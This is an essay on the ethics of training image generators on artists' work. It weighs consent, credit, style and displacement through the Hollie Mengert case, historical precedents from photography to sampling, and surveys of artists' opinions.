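In autumn 2022, friends and fans told Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, that someone had made an AI model of her style. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada. Kalu had fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion by training it further on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He released the model publicly, and people used the style by typing "holliemengert artstyle".

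Mengert said she would have refused if Kalu had asked. Lack of consent is rarely this clear, so the case is useful for identifying the moral claim that Kalu violated by not asking her.

Many of the illustrations belong to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which commissioned them, and Mengert pointed out that she couldn't have given permission for their use. If the wrong lay in using property without the owner's consent, then Kalu wronged the clients by using those pictures, and their permission would have made it acceptable. That permission probably wouldn't have made Mengert feel much better. Locke's argument has the same problem with commissioned work, because an artist who sells a picture outright sells the property that her labour gave her.

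Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors claim authorship of a work even after they have transferred the economic rights in it. They can also object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation. But the article covers works the author made, and Mengert didn't make the model's images of princesses in forests. She also didn't want to be named, and said that the biggest thing for her was "that my name is attached to it". Kalu thought of using her name as credit, and told Baio he had done it partly because he didn't want to seem to be hiding her influence.

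The legal scholar Zachary Catanzaro argues that copyright should focus on moral rights such as these, because the profit motive will matter less once automated work costs almost nothing. If he is right, artists should have a right to refuse as well as a right to be named.

Her best claim is control over her name. This claim doesn't depend on any theory of AI, because it has always been wrong to pass off a poem as the work of a living poet who didn't write it. Goetze describes how trolls edited the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's comics to carry racist messages, and she had to tell angry readers that the altered versions weren't hers. European law gives some protection. Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, explains that in a case about parody, the EU's Court of Justice recognised a copyright holder's legitimate interest in not being associated with a harmful message.

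This claim is also easy to satisfy. When Baio relayed Mengert's reaction, Kalu took two minutes to rename the model Illustration-Diffusion and add a note that Mengert wasn't affiliated with it. A generator that never uses anyone's name doesn't violate the claim, so the claim can't support an objection to training in general.

The renamed model still drew the same pictures, but the law gives artists no claim over their style. Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, gives the example of the video game Cuphead, which obviously borrows from early Disney cartoons without infringing anything. A right over style would also bind human imitators, and the owners of famous styles could charge every beginner who learned from them. Mengert also denied that the model had her style. She thought it picked up her textures and some of her colours but missed the expressions and characters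 that get an illustrator hired. She was frustrated that the tool carried her name without drawing like her, which is a complaint about misrepresentation.

The last candidate is a fair return. The blog Copyhype points out that nobody questions whether AI companies should pay their engineers, chip suppliers and power companies, so it seems odd to make an exception for authors. But a chip maker gets paid because it may refuse to hand over its chips, and the comparison doesn't show that artists have the same right to refuse. People often benefit from each other's work without owing anything. A café next to a popular theatre doesn't owe the actors a share of its takings. In Mengert's case there was no revenue to share, since Kalu gave the model away.

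Part of the objection remains. Mengert called the model invasive and wondered whether Kalu, its maker, had thought of her as a brand rather than a person. Perhaps he should have asked her first, even if he had no duty to accept her answer. Someone who plans to base a character in a novel on a friend should probably talk to the friend first, whether or not the friend gets a veto, because asking treats the friend as someone whose view counts. This duty is weaker than a property right, and it is more plausible for a man who picks out one illustrator than for a company that downloads billions of pictures without looking at them.

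Kalu had argued on Reddit that there was no moral difference between Stable Diffusion and models of single artists. He thought people who used the one but condemned the other were deceiving themselves, because both contributed to the destruction of the industry. If permission is all that matters, he was right to treat them alike, since neither he nor the makers of Stable Diffusion had asked for it. Someone who finds his model worse must be responding to something else, such as his use of the artist's name or his choice to target one person.

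### The objection that people learn without asking too

Artists constantly study each other's pictures and almost never ask permission. If training AI on art is theft, learning to paint seems to be theft as well. Goetze sees this as the main objection to the labour argument. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, Matt Perault (2026) defends a "freedom to learn", under which people who can lawfully access information may read, analyse and build on it. He argues that AI should not change that.

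The designer Louie Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, answers that "public" on the web means free to access, not free to use. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, summarises a helpful comparison by the philosopher James McIntyre. A gallery may let visitors in and forbid photography without having to prove that taking a photograph is morally different from looking. A website could likewise admit people and block the programs that collect training data. This works well for whoever owns the site, but Bozenhard objects that most artists don't own the sites where people see their work and have little power over the owners. An artist who wants to set such terms herself needs a claim over what others do with her picture, and whether she has one is still disputed.

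So it would help to find a difference between people and generators that explains why only generators need permission. Several proposed differences are really about competition, and an invented case helps to identify them. Suppose a museum trains a model on five billion pictures from the web, without asking, and uses it only to detect forged paintings. No artist loses work. If a proposed difference implies that the museum needed permission too, it doesn't depend on competition.

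**Scale.** The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the number of pictures a generator can study from the number it can make. People are limited in both, but generators aren't. The number a generator makes matters because it can flood a market, which is a form of competition. The museum resembles a generator only in the number of pictures it studies. Goetze accepts that models that generate nothing may also involve theft, but many people who dislike AI art would probably not object to the museum. If studying one picture without permission is harmless, it isn't clear why studying billions should wrong each artist, unless the number gives the developer some new power over them. Street cameras do give such a power, since tracking everybody all day is worse than glancing at each passer-by. In art, though, the new power is mostly the power to supply pictures that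 artists used to sell. Scale also doesn't help Mengert much, because an art student might easily study more than 32 pictures by someone she admires.

The same essay notes that models need far more examples than people do, and suggests that they may therefore learn from each picture in a shallower way that is closer to plagiarism. One commenter cited a claim from the artists' lawsuit that Stable Diffusion struggled with combinations missing from its training data, such as a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream. An argument based on a technical weakness fails once engineers fix it, and another commenter pointed to a newer model's picture of a corgi in a doghouse made of sushi.

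**Profit.** The reply that companies make money from what their models learn doesn't depend on competition, since the museum could charge for its forgery tests. But profit affects only how much a company should pay if it already owes something. Illustrators also make money from what they learn, and a tour guide who earns a living by explaining a cathedral owes its builders nothing. Kalu made no money, and Mengert still objected.

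**Reciprocity.** A student who learns from Mengert may later thank her, recommend her to a client, or post pictures that other artists learn from. A company that keeps its model and data to itself gives much less back. The queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) felt that generative AI went against relationships of this kind. One compared training to "tracing". Fan artists condemn tracing without permission, but they are happy to draw over a base that someone has offered for the purpose. So artists set limits on borrowing from each other even when no AI is involved. The comparison with training is imperfect, because someone who traces copies a particular drawing.

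The objection from reciprocity is stronger against a secretive company than against Kalu, who gave his model to everyone, including Mengert. It also applies to a hobbyist who studies other people's work for years and never posts anything, yet nobody calls him a thief. In its simplest form, the objection doesn't depend on competition, because it would also apply to the museum if it shared nothing. But people sometimes mean that human newcomers leave older artists room to keep working, and then they are objecting to displacement.

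**Displacement.** Only this reply made Kalu hesitate. When Baio asked whether an artist should have any say, Kalu admitted that the case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". Goetze develops the point from Locke's condition that people may take from the common stock only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze argues that generators take away artists' chances to earn a living by "suffocating the competition", even though training on pictures doesn't use them up. Goetze also applies John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, arguing that here the gains go to large technology companies while badly paid artists lose out.

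Goetze concedes that this injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties to every artist. If payment wouldn't remove it, asking permission presumably wouldn't either. This part of the argument therefore reintroduces scarcity as a moral objection. Some courts and lawyers have moved in the same direction with the theory of market dilution, which *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) discusses.

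Displacement can still make a lack of consent worse, as it does for a worker whose employer secretly filmed her to train her replacement.

### Differences that don't depend on competition

Goetze's best reply to the learning objection is that artists who posted pictures online expected other people to look at them and learn from them, but didn't expect companies to train generators on them, so the companies had to ask. Goetze compares this with social media, where people shared personal details to keep up with friends and companies used those details to target advertising. The museum would have to ask as well, so this reply really is about consent.

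The argument from consent needs a default rule for uses that nobody foresaw. Goetze, following Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, holds that using other people's information without permission is wrong by default, as when someone secretly copies another person's notes. But notes are private. A historian who counts the hats in ten thousand portraits posted online also uses them in a way the painters never expected, and few people would say that she needs every painter's permission first.

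Expectations also change. An artist who posts a picture in 2026 knows that companies may train on it, but it would be strange if her complaint were weaker than in 2015 merely because companies have ignored artists for so long. Goetze could reply that people can know about a practice without accepting it. Some writers explicitly refuse. *Don’t train your model on my novel* describes statements forbidding AI training on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels. These statements probably have no legal force, but they make it clear that the novelists have not agreed to training.

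McIntyre, again as Bozenhard reports it, offers another difference between human learners and models. If creators had a broad right, rather like a patent, to control every use of their work, human learners' freedom of thought would usually outweigh it, because we can't forbid people to think about what they have seen. A model has no freedom of thought to protect, so the creators' right would still apply to it. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such a broad right. The model's engineer is also a person, and she might say that analysing pictures with a computer is one of the ways she thinks about them.

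Bozenhard prefers to start from responsibility. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons, but we can't do this with a model because it isn't a person. Bozenhard calls the human artist's responsibility "inspirational responsibility" and thinks creative life would suffer without it, since it supports originality, trust and proper credit.

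An obvious reply is that developers are people and can answer for what their models learn. Bozenhard responds that responsibility may then be spread among too many of them. That could be true of a large company, but in the Mengert case one man chose 32 pictures, explained his reasons to a journalist and changed the name when he heard that Mengert was unhappy. He was answerable throughout, but she had still not consented. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right, if any, would follow from the idea.

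### Consent in platform terms

Many artists have formally agreed to let companies train AI on their work, because they accepted a platform's terms when they opened an account. Meta trains its AI on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, and Bozenhard notes that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) takes its standard from medical ethics, where consent counts only if it is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. An illustrator who joined Instagram in 2012 didn't know that image generators were coming, so her agreement wasn't informed. It is harder to say whether it would be voluntary today, because she could leave, but clients find her there. A hard choice isn't enough to invalidate consent, since we usually treat people's consent as real when they accept jobs because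 they need the money. If platforms asked about training separately, she could refuse without losing her audience. European data protection law already requires separate consent for separate purposes when a company relies on consent to use personal data, though many illustrations contain no personal data.

Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that even a careful agreement can be fully informed. A voice actor might agree to a model that reads audiobooks, and the same model could then make him appear to endorse a politician. Their doubt seems right about the actor but too strong as a general rule. A photographer who sells a stock picture doesn't know which advertisement it will end up in, but her consent is still valid because she knows what kind of use she is allowing. The actor is worse off because listeners will think he said those words, which is also Mengert's complaint about the use of her name.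 A contract can deal with some of this by limiting what the model may produce. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), from researchers at Sony AI, argues for consent with more options than a single yes or no.

Consent to training is also very hard to take back. Removing a picture's influence from a trained model may mean retraining the whole model, as Pistilli and Trevelin explain. People can still validly consent to something this hard to undo, as they do with tattoos, but a company should tell artists plainly that they can't reverse the decision.

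Opting out has problems that asking first would avoid. It counts silence as agreement, even from people who have never heard of the dataset. Mantia points out that people constantly repost work they didn't make, and someone who reposts a picture can't consent for its maker. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) questions Stability AI's promise to leave out artists who object, because so many copies and remixes of popular work circulate. The photographer Robert Kneschke tried to have his pictures removed from LAION's dataset in 2023. According to Jenkins, LAION replied that it had nothing to delete and demanded €887 for an unjustified claim.

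### Credit when millions contribute

A list of everyone whose pictures are in LAION-5B would be far too long to read, and a name buried in it would bring an artist no recognition. It would be more useful to know which pictures influenced a particular output, but Silk notes that a single picture has an infinitesimal effect on a model of this size. Removing one illustrator's portfolio would barely change most outputs, although there would be no generator if everyone's were removed.

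Jenkins concludes that the claim should belong to the creative community as a whole, and that individuals shouldn't have to prove their own part in the training. The sums involved support this. If a company divided $100 million a year equally among the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures, each would earn about 1.7 cents, and an illustrator with 300 pictures in the data would get about $5. The same money in a common fund could pay for several thousand grants of about $20,000. But a fund compensates artists without asking for their consent, even those who would have refused it.

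Credit is easy to give when the training set is small. Anyone could have listed Mengert as the source of all 32 pictures, but she didn't want to be listed. Goetze adds that artists don't normally publish a list of sources for their own work, so requiring generators to do so would hold them to a stricter rule than people follow. There may be a good reason for a stricter rule, but it would have to come from a difference between people and models.

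### When one artist agrees and another refuses

Suppose two illustrators paint similar dragons. One licenses her pictures to a company with an image generator, and the other refuses. If the company never uses the second illustrator's work, she has no complaint under the consent argument, even if she loses commissions to the generator.

The case is less simple when the willing artists have learned from the one who refuses. If ten of her imitators each licensed 25 pictures, the company would have 250. By Verma and colleagues' estimate, that might be enough to reproduce her manner without any of her pictures, assuming that imitations work as well as originals for training the model. She could complain only if she had a claim over her style, and in that case her imitators should have asked her permission before imitating it. Without such a claim, her refusal protects her style only as long as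 enough other people refuse too.

An artist can also license something that isn't hers to license. A fan artist's drawing may contain another artist's character, and Mengert couldn't have approved the use of pictures that Disney owned. In these cases the owner has an ordinary complaint, because the company got permission from the wrong person.

Artists who refuse to sign might still feel let down by a colleague who does. If most illustrators hold out for better terms, each one who agrees makes it easier for the company to do without the rest. Union members say much the same about people who work through a strike. The criticism may be fair, but it would apply equally to an illustrator who drew covers at half the usual price.

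## Earlier technologies that made artistic skill less scarce

A camera can take a portrait without using anyone's paintings, and a synthesiser can imitate a violin without using any violinist's recordings. Both let people produce something that used to take years of practice. If people objected to them much as they now object to image generators, lack of permission can't fully explain the objections, because there was nothing to ask permission for. Recorded music and sampling did use other people's work, so they help show which objections payment and permission can resolve.

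### Photography

Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in Paris in 1839. By 1861, about 33,000 Parisians earned their living from photography and its supplies, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Among painters, miniaturists lost the most. They made small portraits on ivory and couldn't match a camera's speed, price or accuracy. Their trade had almost vanished within a generation.

The best-known objection came from a poet. In 1859 Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy" and the refuge of failed painters who were too lazy to finish their studies. He wanted it to go back to being a humble servant of the sciences and arts, like printing or shorthand. An anonymous critic quoted in *AI Art is Theft* wrote in 1865 that a labour of love needs "something beyond mere mechanism at the bottom of it". Neither objection depends on photographers having taken anything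 from painters. (Some photographers did sell copies of paintings and engravings, but that was a separate complaint.)

Photography spread despite the critics' objections, and in 1940 the Museum of Modern Art in New York created a department for it.

These objections count against an explanation based on consent alone, but they support the scarcity explanation less than they seem to. Baudelaire didn't paint for a living, and the miniaturists left no protest as famous as his. His sneer at lazy painters does sound like a defence of hard-won skill, but the critic of 1865, who defined art as "the expression of man's delight in God's work", was objecting to how the pictures were made.

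Some painters welcomed the camera. In 1839, Paul Delaroche called the daguerreotype "an immense service to the arts". He is famous for announcing that painting was dead, but Woodbridge and O'Hare point out that the earliest known source for that remark dates from 1873, 34 years after he supposedly made it.

### Sousa and the licence of 1909

The American bandleader John Philip Sousa complained in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906) that phonographs and player pianos were a substitute for "human skill, intelligence, and soul". He predicted that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, until amateurs disappeared and their teachers had nobody to teach. He also objected that companies were selling marches he had composed on cylinders, discs and paper rolls "without a penny of remuneration" to him.

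Sousa did better when musical skill was common, even though his first complaint sounds like a musician defending a scarce skill. As Warfield (2009) explains in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, amateurs were his customers. They bought his marches in arrangements for piano, zither, mandolin or banjo, learned to play them at home, and then bought tickets to hear his band. An illustrator who sells drawing courses is in a similar position today, since she could lose students as well as commissions to image generators.

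Sousa asked Congress for much less than his fears seemed to require. One newspaper noticed that the bill he supported would only make phonograph companies pay a royalty, not abolish the phonograph. The companies' reply resembles the modern argument for a freedom to learn. S. T. Cameron of the American Graphophone Company told Congress that his company had paid for the sheet music and could therefore record it. Cameron said that if he sold Sousa a patented cornet, he couldn't demand a royalty every time somebody played it.

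The Supreme Court sided with the piano roll companies in 1908, ruling that under existing law a piano roll wasn't a copy of the music. Congress changed the law with the 1909 Copyright Act, which let a composer refuse to have a piece recorded. But once the composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another without permission by paying two cents a copy.

Sousa had wanted more control than that. In 1906 he wrote that if the courts gave him absolute power over his compositions, his name might appear less often in the companies' catalogues. In 1924 he complained that Congress had cost him money twice, first through the compulsory licence and then through Prohibition, which had ruined the market for drinking songs.

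Even so, payment seems to have reconciled Sousa to the machines. In 1923 he praised Thomas Edison, the phonograph's inventor, for doing more than anyone to promote good taste in music, and didn't mention the amateurs. Three years later he wrote that if radio paid composers properly, "its life will not only be long but merry". The Act had done nothing for amateurs or their teachers, so if they had been his main concern, he should still have been worried. Warfield thinks Sousa may have been sincere about amateurs but wrote the essay mainly for financial reasons.

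Sousa hadn't always followed his own principle, either. In 1879, aged 24, he orchestrated and conducted an unauthorised production of Gilbert and Sullivan's *H.M.S. Pinafore* that ran for weeks in New York. American law allowed this, and almost no American manager paid Gilbert and Sullivan anything. His part in the production is a reason to doubt that he acted on principle alone in 1906.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

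The two cents went to whoever owned the composition, so the musicians who played on a record received none of it. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, was more worried about the musicians whom records replaced. Sound films had already eliminated about 22,000 jobs in American cinema orchestras, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. DownBeat (2024) reports that the union's president, James Petrillo, was convinced that records took as much as 60% of live music jobs. On 1 August 1942 he ordered the union's members to stop recording.

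The musicians had agreed to make the records and the companies had paid them, so permission wasn't the problem, but the records competed with live bands. In the test that varies permission and competition separately, this matches the case of a licensed generator that takes illustrators' commissions. The union objected strongly enough to keep its members out of the studios for more than 27 months.

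At first the union had no specific demand. According to the American broadcasters' association, which opposed the ban, Petrillo admitted to a Senate committee that he could only have told the companies he wanted more employment (NAB, 1943). In February 1943 the union proposed that record companies pay a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* recounts that the companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled.

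Decca gave in that September and agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record, according to worldhistory.us. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that RCA's recording manager said the only alternative to agreeing was to abandon the record business.

None of this money went to the musicians on the records. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), published by the union's own New York branch, Local 802 AFM, calls the campaign a war against all recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages. The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, made the first fund illegal. Petrillo called a second strike in 1948, which led to a new fund, and Local 802 AFM notes that this one didn't pay the recording musicians either. The new fund still spends several million dollars a year on live music.

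This settlement makes more sense if the musicians' grievance was lost work than if it was companies' unfair use of their work, because a royalty for unfair use should have gone to the people on the records. The case also shows that artists who agree to train a competitor may have different interests from the artists it competes with, even within the same union.

Woodbridge and O'Hare recommend the settlement as a model for AI and argue that a levy on a new technology always works better than a ban. British radio is a partial counterexample. Sound films had cut the British Musicians' Union from about 20,000 members to under 7,000, and it later fought to limit how much recorded music radio stations could play. According to Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?*, record companies included such limits, known as needletime, in their licences to broadcasters for more than fifty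 years. The limits ended only after a government commission called them a restraint of trade in 1988. Needletime was a clear case of artificial scarcity, but it involved neither a ban nor a levy on records.

### The British motion against synthesisers

The British Musicians' Union probably never banned the synthesiser, despite its reputation for having done so. In January 1982, Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesiser players instead of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May, the union's Central London Branch passed a motion against such instruments. According to a 1983 account in the magazine *Keyboard*, quoted in Retro Synth Ads (2020), the vote was 2–1 and the motion sought to "proscribe and prohibit" electronic devices that imitate other instruments, on stage or in the studio.

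Accounts differ about what happened next. Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, reports that the motion never became official policy and that the union's Executive Committee passed a much more nuanced resolution in November. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* also reports that a ban was never union policy, but describes the committee's resolution as a ban that the union lifted in 1997.

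A 1985 interview supports Duxson. In One Two Testing's *Overtones*, the union's general secretary, John Morton, said that members might grumble about "bloody synthesisers" when they lost work, but that this wasn't "a policy on synthesisers". The historians Martin Cloonan and John Williamson, who wrote a book about the union, say in Scottish Left Review that people have often wrongly accused it of trying to ban new technology.

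Morton was concerned about employers hiring fewer people. If a job was worth ten players, he said, then ten players ought to be working on it. He had never heard anyone object to a musician who imitated a string quartet with a Fairlight, an early computer instrument. But he expected trouble if a commercial arranger hired two string players and a synthesiser to avoid paying for a full section. His rule didn't depend on where the sounds came from, and it matched lost employment only roughly because, as the interviewer pointed out, the imitation quartet might also put four players out of a job.

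The union also opposed machines that did use musicians' recordings. The Mellotron, a keyboard of the 1960s, plays a strip of recorded tape for each note, and according to MusicRadar, the union tried to stop its use. In 2004 the union opposed a plan to replace twelve musicians in the London production of *Les Misérables* with the Sinfonia, a machine that plays stored samples of every instrument in the score. The union's stated reason was the loss of jobs, according to a press release reposted by Atchison (2004) in *Musicians' Union Opposes Introduction of Virtual Orchestra into West End*.

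So the union gave much the same reason for objecting whether or not a machine contained recordings of musicians, which is good evidence that competition alone can produce an objection. It is weaker evidence about consent, because musicians who record samples for such machines have normally agreed to it. MusicRadar's writer once watched an orchestra in Berlin record a sample library and heard no one complain about technology taking their jobs, though the musicians were being paid for the session.

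The London branch didn't get its ban. Some synthesiser players left the union, and others formed the Union of Sound Synthesists to lobby against its policies. Both sides had skills to protect. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Strike Out the Band?*, union officials called it unfair when the Broadway musical *Grand Hotel* replaced eight string players with one synthesiser player, although that player also belonged to the union.

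### Sampling

Sampling means using part of a recording in a new one. It also made musical skill less scarce, since a producer could borrow a drum part without hiring a drummer, but the best-known lawsuits over sampling were about permission.

In 1991 the rapper Biz Markie released a song that used three bars of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)" without permission. The judge opened his ruling with "Thou shalt not steal" and referred the case to prosecutors. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled on a two-second guitar chord that the group N.W.A had lowered in pitch and looped. Woodbridge and O'Hare recount that the judges wrote, "Get a license or do not sample". Another appeals court rejected that rule in 2016, but by then record companies had routinely bought licences for years.

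The owners of sampled music mostly got what they asked for, and an owner who has licensed a sample has little left to object to. The consent explanation predicts this, although an owner who cared only about money would also have sued. Artists disagreed about whether reuse requires consent. *AI Art is Theft* notes that some artistic communities embraced collage and audio sampling precisely because they reuse existing work without authorisation.

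Public Enemy's producers had built tracks from dense layers of samples. According to Woodbridge and O'Hare, the need to license each sample made that style commercially impossible. Hip-hop survived with fewer samples. A company that wanted to train an image generator on billions of pictures would need far more permissions than any album did.

### Why a few cases can't settle the question

People were hostile to photography and synthesisers even though neither used artists' work, so people can object to a machine that makes skill less scarce even when nobody has taken anything. This favours the scarcity explanation over the claim that objections are only about consent. It doesn't show that consent is unimportant to people who object to image generators, because their objections may have a different cause from the earlier ones.

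The settlements don't support either explanation over the other. Royalties satisfied Sousa, who said companies had taken his work, but they also ended a strike by musicians who said they had lost jobs to records. If money can settle both kinds of dispute, a settlement doesn't show which kind it resolved. No payment helped the miniaturists or revived the custom of families singing together in the evenings.

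The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Woodbridge and O'Hare find the same pattern of ridicule, panic and settlement in every creative technology they examine from 1839 to 2022, but their chapter is a history of resistance, so it probably wouldn't include a tool that made skill less scarce without upsetting anyone. A better test would list all the tools that made some creative skill less scarce in a given period, whether or not anyone objected, and then compare reactions to tools that used artists' work with reactions to tools that didn't.

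The surviving evidence also doesn't show what an ordinary portrait painter or violinist minded most. Some of it comes from union leaders, who will talk about jobs whatever else their members feel, because a union's purpose is to protect its members' work. Baudelaire was a professional critic, and Sousa was lobbying for a bill.

People have also embellished some of these stories. Delaroche probably never said that painting was dead, and the Musicians' Union probably never banned the synthesiser. Both legends make the objectors look more foolish than they were, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss today's objections too.

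## What artists and the public say they object to

Researchers have asked many artists what they object to about image generators. Artists complain about lost work and missing permission, often in the same sentence, so counting complaints does little to show which concern matters more. The more useful answers come from people who drop one demand but keep another, such as an artist who doesn't want to be paid but still objects.

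### An early survey of 459 artists

Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023, so their results reflect early opinions. They recruited about half through social media, flyers and emails to artists' groups, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Respondents only had to identify as artists or work in a related field, and fewer than half called themselves professionals.

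About 62% of respondents agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that AI art models are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. Eighty percent said developers should have to disclose in detail what art they train on.

Lovato and colleagues also asked what compensation people would consider fair for the use of their own art in training. Respondents could choose more than one answer from a list. The table groups the 465 answers.

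| Fair compensation for training on my art | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, I would donate it | 82 | 18% |
| None, I don't need to profit | 22 | 5% |
| None, but for-profit companies shouldn't profit from it | 106 | 23% |
| None, but nobody else should profit from it | 27 | 6% |
| A flat fee or a share of profits | 170 | 37% |
| A tax on those who profit | 6 | 1% |
| Not comfortable with any of these, or other | 52 | 11% |

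The four "none" rows add up to 51%, or 237 answers. Lovato and colleagues conclude that half of the respondents needed no payment but cared about who was profiting. Concern about profit fits only 133 of those answers, since the other 104 set no conditions. People who offered to donate their work were much more likely to call AI art a positive development, so many of them probably had no objection to explain.

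The 133 answers are hard to explain by economic concerns alone. An artist who cared only about lost income should want a fee or a share of the profits. These artists asked for neither, but still didn't want companies or anyone else to profit from their work, which sounds more like an objection to being used.

Economic self-interest could also explain this preference. A training fee would probably be tiny, whereas barring for-profit companies from using artists' pictures could take many commercial generators off the market and bring commissions back. An illustrator who cared only about her income could therefore sensibly choose the ban, even though that answer seems unrelated to money. This explanation works less well for respondents who had no income from art to protect, and a sample with so many non-professionals probably included quite a few of them.

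Only six respondents chose the tax, although it could make generated work more expensive and so should appeal to artists who are protecting their income. Even with a bigger sample, this wouldn't be a strong test of that motive, because the question was about compensation for the use of one's own art, and a tax that goes to the government isn't obviously compensation.

In the appendix to their survey, Lovato and colleagues report that 117 of 198 professionals (59%) saw AI as a threat to art workers, compared with 151 of 229 non-professionals (66%). If income were the main worry, professionals should feel more threatened than hobbyists. But the gap is small enough to be chance, and a hobbyist can agree that AI threatens other people's jobs. Professionals were more likely to strongly agree that disclosure should be compulsory (59%, compared with 41% of non-professionals).

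Disclosure isn't the same as consent, however, and none of the questions was about whether developers need permission. AIhub's *Understanding artists perspectives on generative AI art and transparency ownership and fairness* (2025) attributes the demand for disclosure to a fear that companies will use art without acknowledgement, consent or compensation. That is plausible, but an artist might also want disclosure so that she can sue, or find out whether her work was used.

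Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed the answers of 252 practising artists in the United States. Only 104 saw AI as purely a threat or purely a benefit. Across five topics the artists held 137 different combinations of views, and just 7% shared the most common one. Some of this variety arises because the reanalysis distinguishes 24 positions on ownership and 37 on compensation, so a single different answer can put two artists in different combinations. Still, some combinations are surprising. Eighteen artists thought that AI threatened art workers but welcomed it anyway, wanted disclosure, claimed ownership of output in their style, and would have donated their own work for training.

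The reanalysis also shows how easily a questionnaire's wording can be mistaken for respondents' own. It quotes three free-text comments to illustrate how specific artists' views are, but one of them, a call for a new tax, matches a sentence in the questionnaire word for word. The questionnaire offered no such sentence for artists who simply wanted companies to ask them first, so they would have had to write that in under "other".

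### What interviewees would give away

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers. Almost all wanted companies to ask before using their work, but almost all also thought AI wasn't yet good enough to replace them. So their wish to be asked didn't depend on already feeling threatened, even if some expected to refuse more often once AI could replace them.

Several interviewees cared more about personal projects than about paid work. One product designer said he didn't really care if a company trained on the designs he made for his job, but would be "mad" if it used his personal ones. Attachment explains his answer better than a wish to protect his income, since the designs he makes at work are the ones that earn his salary. Some employees said more simply that they didn't mind because their company had paid for the work and owned it.

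A freelance creative writer in the same study felt that a piece of writing belonged to the buyer once she had sold it, and she didn't mind the buyer training AI on it. But she still worried about what would happen to her industry, where it is already very hard to make a living, once AI could write a convincing novel, and better consent procedures wouldn't address that worry.

All 20 interviewees wanted compensation, but this finding is less informative. Kyi and colleagues built the study around consent, credit and compensation, and few people will tell an interviewer that they would rather not be paid. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts and a freelancing site, so the agreement may not extend much beyond this group.

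The 15 queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* in spring 2024 had less money at stake. Only one made a living mainly from art, though several others sold some. Two of them made comparisons that separate permission from competition fairly cleanly:

- The fan artist who likened training without consent to tracing thought that a model trained on a consensual dataset would be more ethical. Here the permission changes and the competition needn't.
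- An embroiderer and fan fiction writer thought that using AI for one's own purposes was "fine, perhaps", but was much less comfortable if it took people's jobs or made a profit. Here the competition changes, while the model and its training data can stay the same.

Both concerns mattered to at least one person in a group that mostly wasn't defending its own income. A hobbyist who worries about illustrators' jobs out of sympathy is still worried about competition. One artist thought people wouldn't be having these arguments if artists didn't need to earn money from art.

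Consent didn't resolve all of the artists' concerns. One said that consent would make AI feel "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use the model to make sexual or derogatory pictures. Another didn't trust companies to respect an opt-out and had stopped posting art online.

Five of the artists talked about whether art had a soul, which sounds like the process objection. But some of the explanations were closer to signalling. One artist said a photorealistic image seen online would be cool as a photograph but amazing as an acrylic painting. The embroiderer didn't object to machine embroidery, because the people who make it don't try to pass it off as handmade.

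The recruitment materials invited artists with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI, but nine of the 15 participants disliked or strongly disliked it and only two liked it. People with a grievance may be more willing to spend an hour talking about it. The researchers also point to an American survey in which trans, non-binary and disabled people viewed AI more negatively than others, so the hostility in this sample may not be typical of artists.

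### Seventeen painters over five years

A single interview can't show whether an objection survives when the technology improves. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. Eleven were professionals at the start, and 13 took part every year. The painters rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with a set of statements.

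| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a positive attitude to using generative AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarification | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Concern that AI would reduce demand for artists' work fell after 2022, while concern about copyright kept rising. This seems to be good evidence for the consent explanation, because if people raised copyright only to hide a fear of competition, the two concerns should have fallen together.

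The wording of the copyright statement undermines the argument, because it concerns who owns AI-generated works, not whether companies may train on painters' pictures. A painter who has started using AI for clients has a new reason to want ownership settled, because she needs to know whether she owns what she delivers. An enthusiast with no objection to training could also give the statement a ten.

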